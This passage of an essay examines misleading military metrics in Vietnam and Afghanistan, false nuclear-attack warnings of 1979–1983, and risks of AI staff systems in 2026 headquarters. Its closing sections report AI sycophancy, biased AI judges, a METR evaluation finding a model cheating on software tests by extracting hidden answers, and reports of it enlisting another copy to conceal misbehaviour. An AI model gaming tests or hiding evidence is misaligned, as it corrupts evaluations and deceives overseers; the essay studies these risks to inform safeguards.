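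Webb, drawing on the psychologist William McGuire, lists several ways people protect a favoured view from data that contradict it. They can ignore the data, bury them under other data that fit, discredit the source, or decide that the subject isn't important. They can also reinterpret what the data measure, for example by treating disappointing tax receipts as evidence about public confidence rather than the economy. MACV's decision to count only part of the enemy's organization looks rather like this last method, although it had some military justification.

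Organizational pressures also help doubted figures keep their authority. Subordinates try to report what they think a superior wants to hear, and Webb thought this did the most damage when the superior had wanted a straight account. Colleagues who discuss a report before signing it may also produce "pseudo-confirmation", in which five signatures look like five independent opinions. An officer who objects too often loses influence, so he saves his objections for the cases that matter most to him, and a reader cannot know about his other doubts.

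The model fits many of the known cases, perhaps too easily. Webb reviewed psychological research and illustrated it with anecdotes, but he did not test the model on wartime indicators. Inertia can preserve optimism in Saigon and alarm in Moscow, so the model does not predict the direction of an error. It is also unclear what would refute it. McNamara changed his mind about attrition while the war was still expanding, but Webb allowed for such cases and added that the new opinion would then resist change.

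### Independent readers and rival figures

Webb proposed a "red team" that would interpret the same data as an adversary might. Its members could disagree without looking disloyal, because disagreeing would be their job. He also wanted teams ready to collect information quickly in a crisis, with plans made in advance and baseline data they could use to tell what had changed.

He ended with a list by the political scientist Davis Bobrow, who wanted governments to make people responsible for indicators only if they did not depend on their superiors for promotion and had no programme to defend. Their office would report directly to the highest relevant decision-maker and have no operational duties. Competing experts would know exactly how its indicators worked, so the office could not monopolize them.

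McNamara's systems analysis office met several of these conditions, yet the Joint Chiefs dismissed its informal studies. An office without operational duties is freer to report bad news, but the people who run operations can more easily say that it doesn't understand their work.

Many organizations never create such an office. Officers who had worked on strategy and assessment at Special Operations Command told a War on the Rocks author that nobody was truly responsible for judging how well the command's strategy had worked and using the findings in future plans. Each leader cared little about what had happened before he took command. In such a headquarters, an official who distrusts a figure has nothing to replace it with and would find it hard to defend leaving a blank on a briefing slide.

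Yet a rival figure does not always displace the official one. The CIA gave up its higher estimates of enemy strength in the negotiations of 1967. Its lower estimates of truck losses fared better, perhaps because the agency could use its own formula without Seventh Air Force's consent. A rival figure probably helps most when the people who calculate it can circulate it without negotiating.

### The wish for certainty

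Martin van Creveld looked for a cause beyond any one headquarters. In *Command in War* (1985), he argued that commanders have always sought certainty and that better communications have never provided it. An army that can gather more information also needs more time to process it, and he thought the American command in Vietnam had produced more reports than it could handle. He preferred to organize an army so that its units could act on less information. For what a commander still had to know, he recommended a "directed telescope", meaning a trusted officer or some other source outside the normal reports through which the commander looks directly at whatever worries him. The encyclopedia article *Martin van Creveld* credits him with popularizing the term.

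In *Crack in the Foundation*, McMaster (2003) made the related argument that the Pentagon's plans for future wars relied on an unfounded assumption that information technology would lift the fog of war.

Van Creveld's advice suits a battle better than a long war. A general can let a battalion commander decide how to take a hill, but a president cannot delegate the decision to stay in Vietnam or Afghanistan, and he needs some view of the whole country to make it. A directed telescope can also fail if the officer sent to observe shares his commander's expectations, or if his hosts manage what he sees, as McCloskey's hosts apparently tried to do.

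In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards argued that Americans in the Cold War came to imagine the world as a single system that they could watch and control from a centre, and that computers supported this idea both as machines and as a metaphor. His opening example was Igloo White. His argument helps explain why such projects attracted money before anybody knew whether they worked.

It is less convincing about what officials believed afterwards, since much of Washington discounted the truck claims. The body count, probably the most influential number of the war, also didn't need a computer. Soviet leaders had a computer index too, and the explanation offered for it was their training as engineers, not an American view of the world.

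### Better metrics, fewer metrics or written reports

Some critics would keep using numbers but choose better ones. Webb borrowed an idea from art experts, who identify a painter by small habits such as the way he draws ears. Someone forging a Rubens will copy the conspicuous features of his style but may not think about the ears. Analysts could likewise look for common, unremarkable signs that nobody thinks to fake. But art experts learn how Rubens drew ears from paintings known to be his, and analysts had no comparable set of hamlets whose true condition was known.

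Cutting the number of metrics is easier. If headquarters in Kabul had asked for 20 figures instead of 2,000, units would have had time to check them. But every officer would have known which 20 mattered, so the pressure to improve each figure might have grown.

Connable wants senior leaders to rely more on written reports from people who know a place. He praises the report on Phong Dinh province for February 1968, in which advisers described serious threats to their mission and recommended what to do about them. They could write about what they knew and admit what they didn't. He judges such reports more honest and accurate than the numbers, but he has no independent check on them either, and in the month after Tet it was easy to see that something was wrong. Written reports can also be as uninformative as statistics. In his narrative assessment for September 1967, Westmoreland assured his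 superiors that the morale and fighting spirit of South Vietnamese units in one region "continue to be good".

By 2012, USAID's stabilization unit in Kabul was also asking for "creative, flexible, pragmatic, and contextual thought", according to NDU Press (2017). The request was sensible, but it would not have helped an official choose between two districts.

That year the NATO-led force tried a system in which staff answered a set of strategic questions in prose and judged campaign tasks against written standards, with a narrative for each. Jonathan Schroden, who helped design the system, reports in his chapter for Williams and colleagues that its first five rounds led senior leaders to act, and he calls it a best practice. But he was evaluating his own work, and he judged it by whether leaders acted, which is easier to establish than whether they were right. Combining standards with narratives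 still seems better than using either alone, because a written standard lets readers compare districts and a narrative can explain why a district met it.

Length remains a problem for written reports. In 1969 MACV limited each province report to four pages to make it easier to read. South Vietnam had 44 provinces, so a complete set could run to 176 pages a month. A staff officer could have read them all, but he would have had to summarize them for the president and decide which of the advisers' doubts to leave out.

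## Computer warnings of missile attack that were checked in time

Officials in Saigon and Kabul kept quoting doubtful figures for years, but officers rejected three false warnings of nuclear attack within minutes. American command posts received computer warnings of incoming Soviet missiles in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet satellite system reported an American launch in September 1983. In each case, officers decided that no attack was under way before anyone did something irreversible.

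### Two ways to detect a missile

Both American alarms came from the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD collected data from satellites and radars and sent the results to the Pentagon, to a reserve command post in Maryland, and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

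The Senate Armed Services Committee had two of its members investigate the alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the system was supposed to detect every attack twice. Satellites would detect the heat of the missiles' engines shortly after launch, and then radars would track the missiles. Radar would pick up missiles fired from submarines near the coast after a few minutes, and those fired from the Soviet Union, which took about 30 minutes to arrive, several minutes later. Other sources of heat can trigger a false satellite warning and space debris can trigger a false radar warning, but one cause is unlikely to trigger both.

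Officers discussed doubtful signals in conference calls, starting with a missile display conference among duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 more about signals of a possible threat to North America.

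### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data got into the live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same data appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, so an officer who telephoned another command post to compare screens would have found that they matched, because the error on both came from the same computer.

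PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats the common story that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and reports that, four months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether the fault lay with a person, the computer or both.

NORAD launched ten fighters. The aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war also took off, without the president. Meanwhile, officers reviewed the raw satellite data, checked with the radar stations, and found no sign of an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data ran for three minutes, and that NORAD was confident there was no attack eight minutes after the data first appeared. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the second figure at six minutes.

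NORAD later told Senator Hart that its officers had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. That may be true, but it was also the most convenient answer to Hart's question, which was why nobody had told the president. NORAD had earlier asked for money for a separate test computer and did not get it. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

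### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that composed these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers saw nothing unusual because their own screens received data by another route, and they had no display of the messages they were sending.

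After an error lasting six seconds on May 28, the first serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington on June 3. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described it to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and soon 200 |
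| Under 2 | SAC orders its crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles from the Soviet Union |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, then 220 that have supposedly landed already |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC's alert ends |

SAC telephoned NORAD early on and learned that it had no sign of a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, so the duty officers could see that it contradicted the warning.

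The conference continued after the doubt about an attack had been resolved. The Pentagon's duty officer had called it partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat, but standing procedures also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff whenever such a conference was called. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that no missiles were coming. The president's command aircraft taxied into position and stopped there, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser.

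Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. A program it had installed to catch the error did not work, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles while the Pentagon's showed six. Bomber crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but Brown's memorandum mentions only a lower-level conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, supports Brown's account.

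The best-known story about these alarms comes from Brzezinski. He told Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, that his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 9, 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm did begin in the middle of the night and a chip that turned zeros into twos might have produced the figure of 2,200, though not 250.

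GAO blamed both the chip and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. NORAD added checks, gave its officers a display of what they were sending, and stopped using the attack format to test the lines. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, they first had to compare NORAD's data with sensor data. The chip diagnosis was never quite certain. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again.

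### Petrov and the satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The data came from fairly new early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that a satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

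The basic facts of the Petrov incident are well established. General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made it public in the 1990s, and even Miles, who is sceptical about Able Archer, accepts that Petrov's superiors believed him. No full Soviet record of the night is public, and the published accounts describe no precaution comparable to the starting of engines at American bases.

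Petrov's reasons and his state of mind are known mainly from interviews he gave many years later. He recalled thinking the odds were about even that the warning was real. He doubted anybody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the radars had not confirmed the launch. But he also said he had decided within about five minutes, when missiles from the United States would probably still have been beyond the horizon of Soviet radars. If so, the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence when he made his report and became strong only later. He said he was sure only when more than 20 minutes had passed and nothing had landed.

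In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations disputed the claim that Petrov alone had prevented a war, saying that a launch would have required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in making its controls look safe. Still, if Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, the officers above him could also have noticed that the radars showed nothing. No one knows whether they would have waited for the radars.

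### Why these warnings were easy to refute

If a warning of missile attack is true, radars will soon detect missiles, and there will be explosions within about half an hour. Bayes's rule, which was also used for the revised hamlet grades, shows how much less likely an attack becomes when the radars detect nothing.

Suppose he looks at the screen and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the attack is real. The radars would miss a large attack once in 1,000 times, and in 99 percent of false alarms they would correctly show nothing. (All these numbers are invented.) If they show nothing, the chance of an attack is now:

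(0.10 × 0.001) ÷ (0.10 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0001

That is about 1 in 9,000. Suppose an official in Saigon thinks there is a 10 percent chance that insurgents secretly run a hamlet, and he hears that nobody attacked it this month. If a quiet month is equally likely whether or not insurgents run the hamlet, the chance is still 10 percent, and a hundred more quiet months would not change it. The VRYAN score had the same defect. It came with no date by which the Americans would attack, so a peaceful year was compatible with a score of either 45 or 65.

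NORAD's duty officers dealt with possible threats about twice a week and soon learned whether each one was real. The lieutenants who interpreted the sensor printouts in Thailand had asked for that kind of feedback but seldom got it. The Tet offensive eventually tested the count of enemy regulars, and the North Vietnamese tanks that attacked in 1972 tested the estimates of traffic through Laos, but each test came only once, as a disaster, after years of decisions based on those figures.

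A quick check is useful only if it relies on a source independent of the warning. The faults of 1979 and 1980 were in NORAD's computers and communications, so sensor data could be used to check the warnings. But on October 3, 1979, the sensor was wrong. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported to Brzezinski that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

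### Luck and low tension

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements conflict less than they seem to. SAC's bomber crews started their engines in response to missiles that did not exist, but the bombers never left the ground in June, and an attack would have required many more decisions. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and begin one of their own, an American defence official would not rule it out.

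According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the outcome could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm. This is a serious objection because such a coincidence was plausible. On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980). If the chip had failed that night instead of eleven weeks later, the sensors would have shown real missiles during the false alarm.

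Having enough time to check was also a matter of luck. Brzezinski believed a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In November 1979, NORAD needed six or eight minutes to rule out an attack, so in a real crisis the deadline could have passed before NORAD finished checking. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that plans to launch while under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

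Low tension is a weaker explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that officers doubted the 1979 warning from the beginning because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. But those relations were already strained, and by June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The alarm of September 1983 came at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. In the invented example, an officer who began 90 percent sure of an attack would still be less than 1 percent sure once the radars showed nothing. The radars would therefore reassure a frightened officer almost as much as a calm one, but he might not wait for them.

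### Only the disasters that did not happen

Studying only three alarms that ended well could make safeguards seem more reliable than they are. One way to correct for this is to include a quick check that failed. On September 1, 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defence forces shot down the Korean airliner, which they had taken for an American spy plane. The fighter pilot was close enough to see it, but his commanders did not make proper use of this fast, independent check.

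Another way to judge the record is to count all the alarms, including the forgotten ones. None of the 147 possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 led to an irreversible decision. If the alarms were comparable and independent, that record is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent, or roughly two failures a year. Most of the alarms were probably trivial. For the four or five that reached a threat assessment conference, the same calculation allows a failure rate of up to around half.

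The record also covers only false alarms. Since no attack ever came, nobody knows whether the same officers would have recognized a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the data of June 3 were wrong, and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Brown had the same worry, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

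## Which lessons carry over to AI staff systems

The officers who rejected the false missile warnings had sensor data that bypassed the faulty computers. Officials in Saigon and Kabul rarely had anything comparable. American headquarters now use AI for some of the reading, summarizing and planning that staff officers used to do, and the old cases help show where AI could mislead a commander.

### What the systems do in 2026

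The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, puts satellite images, radar tracks, ship positions and intelligence on one screen and picks out possible targets. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (May 2026) that the system gives everyone from operators in the field to the president the same picture. He also said that European Command has turned its version into a replacement for its old operating picture.

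*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users doubled between January and September; the war with Iran began in February. The Pentagon had ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own funding by the end of September. The Marine Corps expanded its access on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Maven's newer uses include force readiness, the subject of the Afghan ratings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

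In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge (DefenseScoop, 2025). Its intended uses are developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and "strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). The hamlet grades and the order of battle were also meant for strategic assessment. Indo-Pacific Command was due to try Thunderforge in an exercise in June 2025 (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

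*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of material in Breaking Defense, reports that both Indo-Pacific and European Command were using Thunderforge by October 2026. It also reports that in tests by an unnamed research organization, planning teams with AI finished their analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with results at least as good. The same figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's e-book. The figure may be right, but the seller is its only public source.

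GenAI.mil offers general-purpose chatbots to the department's three million personnel. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Graham (2026) gives the latest count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the platform is for unclassified work and that officials do not intend to use its models in combat. Still, nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps have used it for staff work, producing a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. That job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

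Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, is the clearest example of AI summaries reaching a commander. In *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), the command's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, said that General Randall Reed could ask each morning what had happened in the last 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Four or five people used to spend hours on this. Another tool read State Department cables and summarized those likely to affect the command, such as those about restrictions on flying over a country. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* notes that nobody has independently verified the time savings.

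Officials have mostly measured the success of these systems by activity. Stanley told Congress that Maven had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and that the question was no longer whether it worked. Harper gives the period as 38 days, or about 340 targets a day. The target count resembles the tons of bombs and artillery rounds that pleased General DePuy after Operation Attleboro. It shows that American forces struck many targets quickly, but not how many the system had identified correctly or how much the strikes weakened Iran.

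### The six steps again

Suppose the general in charge of the invented district gets an AI staff system. He can ask how much of the district the government controls and get a two-paragraph answer without choosing a proxy for control himself. The system still has to use something in the files as a proxy, and if attack reports are the most plentiful, the answer will probably depend on them. His old staff knew it had chosen attacks. With the new system, the choice may go unnoticed, and rewording the question may change it.

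Most of the reports still come from people with a stake in the result. Maven reduces this problem, since it draws on images and signals as well as written reports. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* says Maven uses more than 150 sources. But a satellite cannot show whether a village pays taxes to insurgents, so the system would still need the district chief to report that.

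The district chief may also use a chatbot to write reports. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil for reports to their overseers, and units could write their reports to headquarters the same way. In 1967, the Pentagon's analysts could at least tell from vague after-action reports that some claimed kills might be unfounded, but a unit with a chatbot could supply a detailed, plausible story for every claim.

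The weights are harder to inspect than they were in Vietnam. Dell and Querubin could reconstruct the revised hamlet scores with enough archival work. A large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, typically has billions of parameters, none of which is simply the weight given to a school or a night attack. An officer can ask for an explanation, but it is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced its answer.

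The old computer also gave the same grade whenever it received the same answers. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot, when questioned about military tasks, sometimes changed its answers for no apparent reason, and treats this inconsistency as a major concern. If the general's summary describes the district as "mostly secure" in May and "contested" in June, he cannot tell whether the district has changed or only the wording. His staff could find out by running the May reports through the system ten times.

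Caveats can disappear at every level of summary. Suppose the adviser notes that he saw only four of the ten villages, and each summary has an 80 percent chance of keeping that remark. After four levels, from battalion to corps, the chance that it survives is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) is about the same problem in medicine, where a doctor who relies on a summary that omits a clinical trial's limits might prescribe an unsafe treatment. It compares AI summaries with the original articles and with summaries by experts. A headquarters could make the same comparison with its own archive and count how many of the advisers' doubts each kind of summary kept.

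Using one AI to check another may make this worse. Developers often have a language model grade other models' answers, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews research on the biases of such judges. They give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty and higher scores to answers that appeal to authority. If a headquarters let a model choose the best of several draft summaries, it might reject the one that listed six villages as unvisited.

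A commander's decision can rest on an early guess by the AI. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a demonstration in which an analyst asks a chatbot what enemy unit might be in an area, and it answers that the unit is possibly an armoured battalion. The analyst can then send a drone to look, or ask for options to give the commander, such as an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team. If the analyst skips the drone, the options still assume an armoured battalion is there, but the commander may see only the options.

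Actions then change the next round of data, as they did when low hamlet grades led to bombing. With AI, this loop could run much faster. The revised hamlet grades reached the provinces weeks after the advisers filled in their forms. Stanley reports that Maven has cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. In the invented district, a system that sends patrols wherever there were attacks last week will receive more reports from those places and fewer from everywhere else, so after a month the unpatrolled villages will look safe. Speed could also help, because a harmful effect might show up in days instead of a year. But somebody would have to compare places where the system's advice was followed with similar places where it wasn't.

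### What is new

A reader who sees a score of 70 is likely to wonder how somebody calculated it. In the 1967 estimate of enemy strength, anyone could see that the militia had no figure. But a paragraph stating that "security continues to improve in most of the district" doesn't show which data are missing. Westmoreland's narrative assessments had this defect too, though human writers often reveal the gaps in their knowledge. An adviser who knows six of ten villages only by hearsay will tend to write less about those six, or write more vaguely, whereas an AI system can write equally smooth prose about all ten.

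Its answers may also favour what the reader already thinks, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in economic and social tasks, such as investing money or supporting a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot before deciding. On average, the chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

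Conversations with the chatbot moved participants away from their first leaning, bringing the choices of the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made participants slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that its answers contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. When they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but choices were still not significantly more extreme than without a chatbot.

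This is good evidence against the simple story that a general who consults a flattering machine becomes surer of his mistake. But the participants knew which way they leaned and took part in the conversation. In a headquarters, a colonel might ask the question and send the general only the answer. The general would read eight arguments for attacking and five against, without knowing that the colonel had favoured attacking from the start.

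An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps on its own, can also favour a view earlier, while it is collecting evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes between favouring a claim when judging evidence and favouring it when choosing what evidence to look for. During Operation RYAN, analysts in Moscow received lists of warning signs because Moscow had asked for them. An agent that searches thousands of files for proof that the enemy is weakening could make the same mistake even if none of the files were false.

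Better models may not solve this. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) asks whether capable models are less likely to let irrelevant features of a request change the conclusions they draw from data, or whether the same ability makes them better at justifying any conclusion. It notes that earlier research had not tested the question directly.

Sharing one model creates another problem, though the argument for this rests more on arithmetic than on experiment. The hamlet advisers' random errors largely cancelled out in the national average. If one model summarizes every district's reports and treats "no incidents reported" as "no incidents", it will make the same mistake everywhere, and averaging won't remove it. Comparing summaries with another headquarters that uses the model won't expose the mistake either, because the summaries will agree, as the screens at NORAD and the Pentagon did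 in November 1979. However, once somebody finds the error, engineers can correct it for everyone at once, which is easier than retraining every adviser in Vietnam would have been.

Finally, an AI system may itself try to raise the score. A district chief hid incidents because his job depended on the figure, but the punch-card machines in Saigon were not rewarded for the grades they printed. Developers train modern AI models partly by rewarding high scores, and some models have learned to get those scores by improper means.

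METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

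METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) that it can complete half the time. The result depended almost entirely on what to do with the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
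| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model is the same. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The share of Afghan police units in the top grade had depended on a similar choice about which units to leave out.

These were software tests, and METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The tests do not show that an AI system in a headquarters has manipulated a summary. But a commander's approval would be even easier to manipulate than a software test score, because he often can't check the answer. A system trained on officers' ratings of its summaries might learn to write summaries that officers like. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence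 of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents.

### What an AI staff could do better

An AI system could attach the original report to every claim in a summary. The general would read that seven villages are quiet, open the adviser's form and find the remark about the four he had visited. In Saigon this would have meant searching a filing cabinet, so hardly anyone would have done it. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, says that Gemini on GenAI.mil retrieves documents and checks answers against Google Search, and that this greatly reduces invented facts. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some users doubt this, complaining that the search results could themselves corrupt the answers. A link also shows only who made a claim, and in six villages that would still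 be the district chief.

It would be easy to repeat an estimate with different weights. The invented hamlet with weak defences and a good school averaged 2.33 for security and 3.56 for development, and got a C because each counted for half. If security counts for a share *w*, the score is:

score = 2.33*w* + 3.56(1 − *w*)

The hamlet's score falls below 2.50, making it a D, only when security's weight exceeds about 86 percent. An officer who learned this would know that the C did not depend on the exact weights, though he might decide that a school should not offset guerrillas at all. A Soviet leader who saw the balance of power calculated with several experts' weights might have asked which expert was right, which is a more useful question than how to raise the score.

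Scale AI wants to do something similar with whole plans. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes agents for Thunderforge that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions. This could expose a plan that works only in good weather. But if every simulation of Afghanistan had assumed that garrisons would fight regardless of what neighbouring garrisons did, the results would all have been wrong in similar ways, and an officer might well have taken their agreement as confirmation.

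AI can probably help most by comparing every report with every other. Reviewers in Saigon barely had time to look for blanks on the hamlet forms. A machine could compare all the forms with last month's and mark answers that had not changed for a year. In an air campaign, it could flag two strikes that had probably hit the same wreck. It could also report each unit's ratio of claimed dead to captured weapons every week. In Operation Speedy Express, that ratio would have revealed the shortage of captured weapons early, and an officer could have gone to ask why.

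Such a system could also keep a record of the instructions it receives. The public learned of Brigadier General Davidson's 1967 instructions to his analysts largely through a lawsuit. If an officer typed similar instructions into an AI system, an auditor could find them beside the estimate, though an officer could avoid leaving this record by giving the instructions by telephone.

### Why the analogy may be weak

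The comparison with Vietnam is weak for much of what these systems do. If the morning summary at Transportation Command gives the wrong number of late flights, somebody waiting for cargo will notice within a day. Even Connable makes an exception for such narrow tasks. The unclassified memos and supply plans on GenAI.mil also have little in common with an estimate of who is winning a guerrilla war.

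A defender of Maven could add that its users can look at the satellite image themselves instead of relying on someone's letter grade, whereas officials in Saigon had only what the advisers had written down. This difference matters most for targets that a camera can see, and much less for loyalty, morale or a garrison's willingness to fight.

Two of the worst failures also had little to do with calculation, and a better computer would not have prevented them. A general's order kept the estimate of enemy strength below 300,000, and Afghan forces collapsed after two presidents had heard plenty of warnings.

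The evidence about AI errors comes mostly from software tests, medical writing and experiments with ordinary people, not from wartime headquarters. None of the studies described here shows that an AI summary misled a commander. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict their results, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to strengthen people's original leanings. They were wrong, though their reasoning must have seemed plausible, and arguments from history could be wrong in the same way.

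The analogy is therefore weakest for transport and paperwork, and strongest for judging the progress of a war or the readiness of an ally, where the truth may take years to emerge. Thunderforge's strategic assessment task and Maven's use for readiness data both fall into the second group.

### Five checks

Sending people to look is the most direct check, because it brings in facts missing from the system's data. The Simulmatics interviews in Vietnam and the search for wrecks in Kosovo both revealed things the official figures did not show. The sample can be fairly small. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen hamlets, they could estimate the share under government control to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 hamlets would narrow this to about 5.

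The main drawbacks of checking on the ground are danger and delay. The Kosovo search had to wait until the shooting had stopped, and in Vietnam the students could not safely enter the worst hamlets. If 15 percent of hamlets are too dangerous to visit, the national figure stays uncertain by up to 15 points, even if inspectors visit all the others. Inspectors also need a better method than asking the district chief, since that would only repeat the answers he already gave.

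A headquarters can also appoint people whose careers do not depend on the result to rate the system and the units that feed it. SIGAR's auditors had no stake in the Afghan ratings and found a top-rated police district that insurgents had overrun. Such raters need salaries, security clearances, access to raw reports and protection from budget cuts. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

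Outside testers have their own limits. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR writes that this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A military contractor would have more reason to restrict what testers publish, since many of the details would be secret.

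Stating uncertainty takes almost no extra work, and it would have helped officials judge claims about the crossover point in 1967. A summary could give a range and the number of villages visited. For grave decisions, it could also describe the harm of being wrong, as the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed after the war scare. Stating uncertainty is harder politically, because an official who tells Congress that between 40 and 75 percent of a country is secure will face difficult questions.

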